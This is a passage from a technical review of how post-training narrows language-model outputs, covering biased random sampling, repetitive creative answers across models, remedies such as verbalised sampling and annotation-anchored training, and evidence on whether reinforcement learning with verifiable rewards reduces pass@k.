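The model had to choose a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. With uniformly random numbers, it would have answered A about 70% of the time. It followed the procedure correctly, but the numbers it chose all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time.

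Writing out the distribution was an easy test, because the prompt already contained the target and the model only had to repeat it. Jang and colleagues' survey experiments are a harder test, since the model has to estimate the distribution itself. A test with coin flips also suggests that models can recognize distributions they can't sample from. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct sets of 100 computer-generated flips and asked whether they came from a coin with a given bias. The model was good at rejecting the wrong biases, but its own flips were clearly skewed.

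A list of answers can have the right frequencies without being random. When GPT-4o was given the same request repeatedly, it listed its 20 answers in almost the same order each time, and its coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. West and Potts found a similar pattern when they asked models for ten random numbers from 0 to 10. A random process would give ten different numbers about once in 650 tries, but this was the most common result for every post-trained version of Llama 3.1.

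Longer lists are also less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 samples from each of 15 distributions. When each sample came from a separate call, ten of the models failed on every distribution. When all the samples came in one reply, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%. A test with 1,000 samples is strict because it can detect fairly small errors.

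### Verbalised rejection sampling

Xiao and colleagues found a way to improve a model's coin flips by adapting rejection sampling, a standard method for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another. To get a coin that lands on 1 with probability 70% and 0 with probability 30%:

1. Flip a fair coin.
2. If it lands on 1, keep the result.
3. If it lands on 0, keep the result with probability 3/7 and otherwise flip again.

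Kept 1s make up 50% of the first flips and kept 0s make up about 21%, a ratio of 70 to 30. In the verbalised version, a program flips the fair coin. The prompt describes both coins and gives the result, and the language model decides whether to accept it.

The researchers tested this on 101 coins, with biases from 0% to 100%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average TV distance fell from 0.20 with direct sampling to 0.06 with the method. Even a perfect sampler would average about 0.03, because the results of 100 flips per coin vary by chance. The method also reduced the error of the other three models.

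The model still has to make a random decision with this method, but errors in that decision matter less. When a model is asked directly for a 70/30 split, an error of 10 percentage points in its choice carries over fully to the result. The same error in deciding whether to keep a 0 shifts the final split by only about 5 points, because the fair coin supplies much of the randomness.

The wording of the prompt also reduced the error, partly by accident. When the researchers removed the outside coin and always proposed a 1, the average error was 0.12, still better than direct sampling. But the model usually miscalculated the acceptance probability, and telling it how to do so correctly raised the error to 0.18. With the outside coin, the same instruction raised the error only from 0.06 to 0.07, so the coin is the more dependable part of the method.

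A program that supplies random coin flips could also draw from the target distribution directly, and Xiao and colleagues accept that this is better when it is available. Their method is more useful as evidence about what models can do than as a practical way to get random numbers.

### Newer models and random-number tools

The problem persists in newer models, although some do better on particular tests. When Jang and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in only 11% of calls and produced 59 different numbers, compared with about 87 expected from a uniform sampler. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls.

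*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tested models on 448 sampling tasks, including named distributions, short programs and descriptions of random events. A model passed a task if a statistical test could not distinguish 100 of its answers from real samples. The best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed 33% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15%, while the older GPT-4o passed 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% when the test used two answers per task but 5% when it used 100, so a user who looks at one or two answers is unlikely to notice the problem. Letting models reason first raised the pass rate by at most 3.5 percentage points on the text and code tasks.

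In September 2026, Żatuchin asked several systems for six different numbers from 1 to 49 (*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, 2026). There are nearly 14 million possible tickets, so 200 random tickets would almost certainly all be different.

| Model | Valid tickets | Different tickets | Share of the most common ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 200 | 8 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 196 | 36 | 26.0% |
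| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 200 | 36 | 38.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 200 | 93 | 22.5% |

Żatuchin could not rule out that the companies' servers had stored and reused some answers, which would exaggerate the repetition. But reuse can't easily explain why Gemini and Grok, which come from different companies, both gave the ticket 7 14 23 31 42 48 most often. The repetition also depended on the wording of the request. Grok's most common ticket made up 8% of its answers to one request for random numbers and 72% when the prompt mentioned a lottery.

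None of these lottery requests came with a random-number tool. Giving a model one can help if it is set up properly. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code. The models called the standard random-number function, but the results were still repetitive, apparently because the system started the generator on every call from the same seed, the value that determines all the numbers that follow. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models didn't always follow the instruction. Calls made at almost the same moment could also produce biased results.

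Putting a fresh random number in the prompt worked well. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could convert it into a uniformly random digit, and those with at least 8 billion into a draw from a normal distribution. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls, so that the model never has to choose a seed.

A random-number tool only helps with choices that someone knows to hand over to it. Zhao and colleagues asked models to write 1,000 medical quiz questions and to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to D. GPT-4o put 47% of them at B and 6% at D. A program could easily shuffle the options afterwards. But a model that writes a story or plays a survey respondent makes many choices that nobody has listed or assigned probabilities to, and the tool doesn't affect those. Even when the model does hand over a choice, the tool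 samples from the probabilities it is given, so if the model's estimate of public opinion is wrong, the samples will be wrong too.

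## Open-ended requests and the sameness of answers

A request for a joke, a story or a metaphor has many good answers, but no correct probability for each of them. Researchers therefore measure how similar a model's answers are to one another and, ideally, compare this with the similarity among answers written by people.

### Repetition within and between models

The best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), began with 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of them as open-ended, and 58% of these asked for creative content. The researchers then had more than 70 models answer 100 requests 50 times each, and analysed 25 of the models in detail.

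The researchers compared answers by the cosine similarity of their meaning vectors, which is 1 for identical answers and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity between a model's own answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers from the 25 models compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

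For comparison, answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 in the study. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They reanalysed the original answers from 43 of the models and found that pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of these pairs above 0.8.

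Jiang and colleagues reported 61% of pairs above 0.8 with a sampling method intended to increase variety. By that figure, answers to the same request pass the threshold two to three times as often as different ideas do. The ratio is rough because the 61% seems to be the share of requests whose average similarity was above 0.8, rather than the share of pairs. Some of the sameness is real, but a similarity of 0.8 doesn't prove that two answers contain the same idea.

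Counting the ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In the original data, 90% of the answers mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, and the answers were even more concentrated than it suggests. Time is an extreme case, since answers about it were among the least varied across the 12 topics the researchers tested on newer models.

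The original study also had no human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might repeat the metaphor too. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark that counts distinct and valid answers, partly fills this gap. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark showed leading post-trained models vary substantially less than human writers.

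### Why separately built models converge

Models from different companies can become more alike even if their post-training has nothing in common. Suppose two base models learn from similar web text. One gives three metaphors probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the other gives them 45%, 35% and 20%. One answer from each will match 37% of the time. If post-training raises both distributions to the power of 3, as in the earlier example of raters who favour typical text, the answers will match 56% of the time, and with a power of 10 they will match 92% of the time.

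Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found evidence that many favourites come from pretraining. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. When asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, the model had a clear favourite metaphor for every topic except hope, even though none of these favourites appeared in the fine-tuning data.

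The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison's share of responses rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison's share stayed at 1% to 12%. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model did not use that comparison and instead compared time to a river in 48% of responses.

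The researchers' conclusion that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. They also found that five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor, among about a thousand examples, were enough to teach it to the model. A commercial post-training dataset could easily contain that much repetition.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". These words are uncommon in published fiction and pretraining data, but they appear in preference data that all the developers probably used. Lighthouse stories are a small minority even in that data, so training apparently amplified a minor pattern.

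*Narrative Flattening* measured how a model's writing changes at each stage of post-training by having four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a self-publishing website. On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's style varied six times as much from story to story as the human authors' style did. This variation fell to 0.84 times the human level after SFT and to about half the human level after DPO and RLVR. The base and SFT versions also received different instructions, which may account for part of the first drop.

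One objection is that post-training edits the model's prose, as a good human editor would. Conflict appeared in 20% of sentences in the human text, 47% in the base model's text and 7.5% in the final model's. Post-training overshot the human level but still narrowed the gap from 27 percentage points to 12.5, so this measure does not support the paper's claim that post-training left the model further from human writing than before. The evidence on style supports that claim better. The distance from the human distribution of styles roughly doubled, and the model wrote in nearly the same style whichever source the story came from.

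The amount of narrowing also depends on the model. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped them. Each question's answers fell into an average of 9.3 groups for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 3.6 for its post-trained version, but 7.9 for a post-trained Mistral model. The chat format may cause part of the narrowing. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) reports that the markers separating the user's turn from the model's make open-ended answers more similar, even at high temperatures.

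### Predicting text and planning it

An older study, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), proposed that some repetition helps a model write well. To test what RLHF models lose as predictors, the researchers first measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, on nine collections of text. RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo predicted text worse than their base models, even on chat data like that used to train assistants. The RLHF models still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection. This suggests that the lost predictive ability is hard to restore, though not that the information is gone.

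When an RLHF model continued its own text, it gave its top token a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, it spread its probability over slightly more tokens than the base model did. Post-training had therefore made the model's predictions more concentrated only on the kind of text it writes.

The researchers next sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They used a stricter sampling setting for the base model so that the overall variety of word sequences was similar for both models. Even so, the RLHF model's most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60% of its answers to a prompt. Its answers often contained the same long phrases in the same order, with more varied text between them.

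The paper calls these phrases anchor spans and suggests that they work as an outline, because a model that will almost certainly reach a particular phrase can write coherently towards it. If so, there is a trade-off between acting over many steps, which requires a model to make its own future predictable, and predicting other people's text, which requires it to keep all the uncertainty in that text.

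The evidence for planning is weaker than the evidence for repetition. Simple classifiers predicted upcoming tokens better from the activations of an RLHF model than from those of a base model. But repetitive text is easier to predict whether or not the model planned it, as the paper acknowledges. A better test would be to block the recurring phrases and check whether the answers become less coherent.

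### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalised sampling tries to recover variety without changing the model. GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split that it couldn't sample from, and this method applies the same idea to open-ended requests. It works as follows:

1. Ask for several answers and a probability for each, for example "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities", followed by the request.
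2. Draw one answer at random, weighted by the stated probabilities. A user who wants several answers can keep the whole list.
3. For more unusual answers, ask only for those with a probability below some limit, such as 0.01.

The reasoning is that even a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever it is asked, so a request for a distribution of jokes should produce a typical distribution instead of the single most typical joke it gives when asked for one.

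*Verbalized Sampling* tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt. The table shows how much the answers varied in meaning on average, out of 100, and people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how different two answers were.

| Task and measure | One answer per request | Plain list of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, variety of meaning | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
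| Stories, variety of meaning | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, variety of meaning | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalised sampling increased the variety of meaning by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and the paper reports that it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. However, asking for a plain list, without probabilities, accounts for 59% to 89% of the gain in variety. Asking for probabilities matters more in the human ratings, where it accounts for most of the improvement on poems and stories.

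An independent test found little benefit from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for as many valid answers as possible to simple questions. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of the valid ones when given a plain request for all of them, 84% when that request also asked for probabilities, and 69% with the original verbalised sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, adding probabilities to the plain request raised coverage slightly, from 89% to 90%. These questions have lists of valid answers, so the results may not apply to poems, but they suggest asking for a plain list first.

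One drawback of the method is that the model must write five stories for a user who wants only one. The basic version also lowered quality somewhat, more so in smaller models, and asking for longer lists lowered it further. Having the model reason first avoided this loss in larger models, which also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

The extra variety can make synthetic training data more useful. A Qwen2.5-7B model averaged 32.7% on three mathematics tests after training on 1,000 problems that GPT-4.1 wrote with verbalised sampling. The same model averaged 30.5% when GPT-4.1 wrote the problems in plain lists, and 26.1% when GPT-4.1 wrote them one at a time.

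Rewording a request also helps vary the answers, but perhaps less than it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for startling imagery or for something most language models wouldn't write. Among answers a model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and many more answers became too unclear to classify.

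### Preserving the spread of topics from pretraining

Prompting also fails to close the gap in variety between base and post-trained models, which seems to grow with model size. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's genre, location, narrative structure and five other attributes, and the researchers used the entropy of the labels to measure variety. Larger base models told more varied stories, but larger post-trained models generally told less varied ones. NoveltyBench had reported this pattern first. Asking post-trained models for several stories at once raised the entropy, but not to the base model's level.

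The researchers attribute this to larger models fitting the post-training examples more closely, including their narrow range of subjects. In their own training runs, more examples also reduced variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that more data can restore variety. The two findings are compatible because SFT moves a model towards the variety of its examples.

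Their remedy separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it. If z is a short description of the content, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is:

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

R is the distribution over subjects, and Q is the distribution over texts about a given subject. Ordinary SFT changes both. Annotation-anchored training tries to change Q and preserve R:

1. During pretraining, place short tags before each passage, such as its topic, location and characters, so that the model learns to predict tags as well as text.
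2. During SFT, put tags between the prompt and the example answer, but exclude them from the loss. The model learns how to write an answer that fits the tags, but nothing directly trains it to prefer the tags in the examples.
3. When a user makes a request, let the model generate tags and then write the answer, and hide the tags.

For example, one story began with tags for Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein. The researchers trained three small models in this way and compared the entropy of their stories with that of stories from ordinary models.

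| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's headline figure of 85% is the best of the three. At the largest size, the annotated model averaged 62.3% accuracy on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, and the ordinary one averaged 62.4%. When the largest model didn't generate tags first, its entropy fell to 7.01, so almost all the benefit depends on generating the tags.

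To test the explanation more directly, the researchers fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in a model's stories followed the variety in its training set, but this dependence was much weaker with annotations.

This is the most convincing remedy for sameness in stories, because it addresses a cause that the researchers tested. It is also the hardest to adopt, because a developer would have to annotate the pretraining data and retrain the base model. Adding tags only during SFT produced little more variety than ordinary SFT. Nobody has shown that the remedy works at the scale of commercial models, or that it still works after the preference training and reinforcement learning that usually follow SFT.

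### Rewarding variety, and what the scores miss

Developers can also change the preference data or the training objective without needing a new base model. *Narrative Flattening* describes two such methods from 2025. Lanchantin and colleagues built pairs in which the preferred answer was good and rare, while Chung and colleagues changed the DPO objective to give more weight to answers that differ from the others. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, get unusual answers from the base model. The post-trained model rewrites them, a filter removes unsafe or unhelpful ones, and DPO then favours those that add something new.

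Other researchers use reinforcement learning. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives the model explicit tokens that select different kinds of answer. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains the base model on more creative writing, because reinforcement learning can only reward stories the model is able to produce.

These methods may raise diversity scores more than they diversify the stories themselves. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening became more uniform even with training designed to preserve diversity. The paper points out that researchers usually judge such training by wording or vector similarity, and a model can score well on both by changing the setting and characters of one basic plot. Its preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies hidden biases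 in the reward, such as higher scores for a particular kind of opening.

The criticism applies most clearly to verbalised sampling and other methods judged by vector similarity. It applies less to annotation-anchored training, whose story test included narrative structure. But narrative structure was one of eight attributes averaged into the score, so the score could improve while plots stayed much the same.

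### Whether readers want variety, and what happens to their writing

Some narrowing may give people what they like. Judges nearly always preferred stories by Olmo 3's fully post-trained models to the base model's. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety on the same task, but Karouzos and colleagues report that judges preferred these models' stories to the base model's only about half the time.

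But an average preference can hide differences between people. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs, and people often disagreed about which answer was better. Reward models matched the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality. If a reward model gives different scores to answers that people like equally, training will favour the higher-scoring one.

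Repetition also has a drawback that a single user can't see. Someone who asks for one story gets one that may seem original, while thousands of others get something similar. *Narrative Flattening* cites two studies of how AI help affects people's writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that it made individual stories better but more similar to each other. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that people who wrote with an instruction-tuned model produced text with less varied wording and content.

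These studies are good evidence that texts written with a model become more alike. They are much weaker evidence for the larger fear in *Artificial Hivemind*, that human thought will become more uniform, because that would require people to write or think more alike even when they aren't using a model. Unaided writing to compare with is also becoming harder to find. When Schaeffer and colleagues paid crowdworkers to answer three of their prompts, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and discarded the results.

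## Reasoning training: success in one attempt and in many

Variety helps even in mathematics, where a problem usually has one right answer, because a model that tries several approaches may succeed with one when the others fail. Researchers measure success over multiple attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

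Here is an invented test with two problems:

| Model | Solves problem 1 | Solves problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% of attempts | 5% of attempts | 27.5% | 98.1% |
| Trained | 100% of attempts | 0% of attempts | 50% | 50% |

The trained model's average success rate in a single attempt is nearly twice the base model's, but the base model overtakes it at k = 3, with an average of 50.9%. In 64 attempts, the base model has a 96% chance of solving the second problem, which the trained model never solves. The trained model is therefore better for someone who asks once, and the base model is better for someone who can sample 64 answers and recognise a correct one, for example by running tests on a program.

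### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual mathematics problems, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, as Olmo 3's RL-Zero models did. The programming and visual tests started with models that had already had some post-training.

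The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

The gap grew with training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

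| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 only slightly. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, so stopping after the first 150 would have avoided most of the narrowing.

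Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ways to reason. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the RLVR version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 at least once, while the base model solved those 19 and four more. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

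Their claim that base models win on every benchmark is too strong. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three of the trained models matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on the 821 test problems, and all six beat it on MATH500, an easier set. The largest lead was at most six problems, and the GRPO model in the comparison had trained for only 150 steps. Still, RLVR may not always narrow a model, at least early in training.

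Raising the temperature didn't fully undo the narrowing. When the researchers raised it until the trained model's entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. RLVR had therefore done more than sharpen the base model's distribution.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection is that a high pass@k can come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A base model whose wrong answers vary more than a trained model's might gain more from lucky guesses.

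Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had solved seven of these. It had at least one sound solution for five of them, one case was unclear, and the other was apparently luck. The trained model had solved six, four of them soundly. There is no sign in this small sample that luck favours the base model. Guessing also cannot easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

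Formal proofs provide an even better test, because a computer checks every step and a model can't succeed through a lucky final answer. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in the language Lean. On 200 theorems, GRPO raised pass@1 from 55.3% to 70.0% but lowered pass@256 from 86.5% to 81.0%, a net loss of 11 theorems. The starting model had already been through SFT, so the result shows narrowing from reinforcement learning, but not narrowing relative to the base model.

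Other studies have reported more favourable results for RLVR. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites some that score the reasoning as well as the final answer, and find that RLVR encourages correct reasoning. It cites others that find longer, carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model solves. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, so their results can't refute this second finding or show whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

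Cai and colleagues also give a reason why ordinary RLVR struggles with hard problems. GRPO samples a group of answers for each problem, and if they all fail, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will fail about 66% of the time. With 32 answers, this falls to 19%. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, though the base model still scored higher.

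Cai and colleagues' remedy is to find problems that the model rarely or never solves in 256 attempts, fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continue with GRPO. Over three rounds of this on five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build on new material, but it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that learning from a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model can solve. At least three of the five starting models had already been post-trained, so the 9.8-point gain is not purely over base models.

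### What proofs of open theorems show

Reasoning models have since proved major open conjectures, so they can do more than repeat arguments from their training text. But this doesn't show that their base models could never have found the same proofs. Testing that would require giving a base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts. A new proof also doesn't show that training preserved variety, because the model may have lost solutions to other problems.

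The distinction between sharpening an old ability and gaining a new one also becomes less useful on long problems. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a test with k = 256. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will complete the proof in 37% of attempts. Every step was already likely under the base model, but in practice only the trained model can complete the proof.

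Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomically large number of attempts, even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. The claim that a base model limits the model trained from it is therefore meaningful only for a realistic number of attempts.

### Why pass/fail rewards can favour a single path

With pass/fail rewards, the optimum keeps all correct answers in their original proportions. As β approaches 0, it approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this limit the filtered model.

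Dymetman argues that real models narrow because they can't represent this distribution. Training then has to choose among the distributions that the model can represent. For two candidates, the difference in the training objective is:

(difference in share correct) − β × (difference in KL divergence from the base model)

One of Dymetman's examples has five possible answers, three of them correct. The first candidate is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in the base model's proportions. The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. Their KL divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22. The second candidate scores higher if the penalty weight β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064, because the small gain in accuracy then outweighs the penalty for the large loss of variety.

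Very accurate distributions also tend to be narrow, because a model can easily memorise one correct answer by giving the right next token a high probability at each step. To preserve the relative probabilities of all the correct answers, it must coordinate its choices across all the paths that lead to them.

Dymetman shows the effect in a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and an answer is correct if the first digit equals the last. But the model's choice of last digit can depend only on the middle one, so the safest strategy is to repeat one digit throughout.

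| β | Probability of 000 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.06 |

There are nine correct answers, and the filtered model's entropy is about 2.0. The same small model could come much closer to the filtered model's distribution, but one of the alternatives Dymetman calculates is right only 39% of the time. Part of the collapse therefore happens because a model with so little memory has to give up some diversity to be accurate.

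Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Large language models are far more flexible than the model in this experiment, but flexibility may not be enough to prevent collapse. When Dymetman gave the model access to both earlier digits, it could represent the filtered distribution but still collapsed if training started from the base model with a small β. Starting from a model trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. Without a KL penalty, the objective scores the filtered model no higher than a model that always gives the same correct answer.

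The analysis also helps explain a disagreement about the direction of the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues found that direction matters little if a model can match its target exactly. When it can't, Dymetman's argument applies, and the choice of divergence determines which errors the model makes.

### Changing the divergence

Kruszewski and colleagues train a model to match the filtered distribution directly. Their training objective ranges from forward KL at α = 0, which favours coverage, to reverse KL at α = 1. This α is unrelated to the one in typicality bias. The table shows results on the 200 Lean theorems.

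| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model before reinforcement learning | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

The method lets a developer choose how much coverage to give up for accuracy in one attempt. At α = 0.9, the model kept most of GRPO's gain and lost only one theorem at k = 256. But α = 0.25 beat ordinary GRPO with a strong KL penalty by only three theorems at k = 256, so the penalty may provide much of the benefit of a low α without a new divergence. The results are also noisy. Moving α from 0.96 to 0.97 lowered pass@256 from 86.0% to 81.5%.

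A strong penalty seems to matter here. Yue and colleagues used a weak one (β = 0.001), and their model's pass@128 was much lower than with no penalty.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the penalty as rehearsal. Before training, they sample eight answers to each problem and set aside the problems that the model already solves reliably. The penalty keeps the model close to its earlier correct answers on these problems, while the model trains on the rest for reward with no penalty. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Bird, the test closest to the training data, and Spider, which uses different databases. When given one attempt, the model always chooses the most likely token.

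| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, recovered about two thirds of the pass@16 loss from GRPO on Bird but less than a third on Spider. Forward KL was no better than reverse KL on Bird at k = 16, but it did better on the unfamiliar databases. Forward KL also prevented forgetting in mathematics. On six mathematics tests that allowed 8 to 64 attempts, the average score was 60.4% before the database training, 61.0% after training with forward KL, 52.4% with GRPO and 48.5% with reverse KL.

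Rehearsing every training problem raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, higher than the starting model's score. But accuracy in one attempt fell to 57.4%, lower than GRPO's.

### Matching a distribution over sampled answers

Distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO) adds a term to GRPO that discourages the model from favouring one answer in a group. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, describe the method:

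1. Sample a group of answers and score each one.
2. Give each answer a target share proportional to exp(reward/α), where α controls how evenly the shares are spread.
3. Calculate the model's own shares from the average log probability per token of each answer.
4. Penalise the squared differences between the two sets of shares, in addition to the usual GRPO loss.

DMPO was tested on optimisation problems such as finding a short route through many cities. Solutions are scored by their quality relative to a standard solver's, and invalid solutions score zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 38.4%. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

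These gains are useful, but they are in answer quality rather than pass@k, so they don't show that DMPO preserves more solutions. The third step is a reason to doubt that it does. Suppose two 400-token answers should have equal shares, and the model's shares are 50.25% and 49.75%. These nearly match the target, but the average log probabilities differ by 0.01 per token, which over 400 tokens makes one answer about 55 times as likely as the other. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also reports lower entropy during training with DMPO than with GRPO. The better solutions may therefore come from something other than greater variety.

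### Rewarding several answers together

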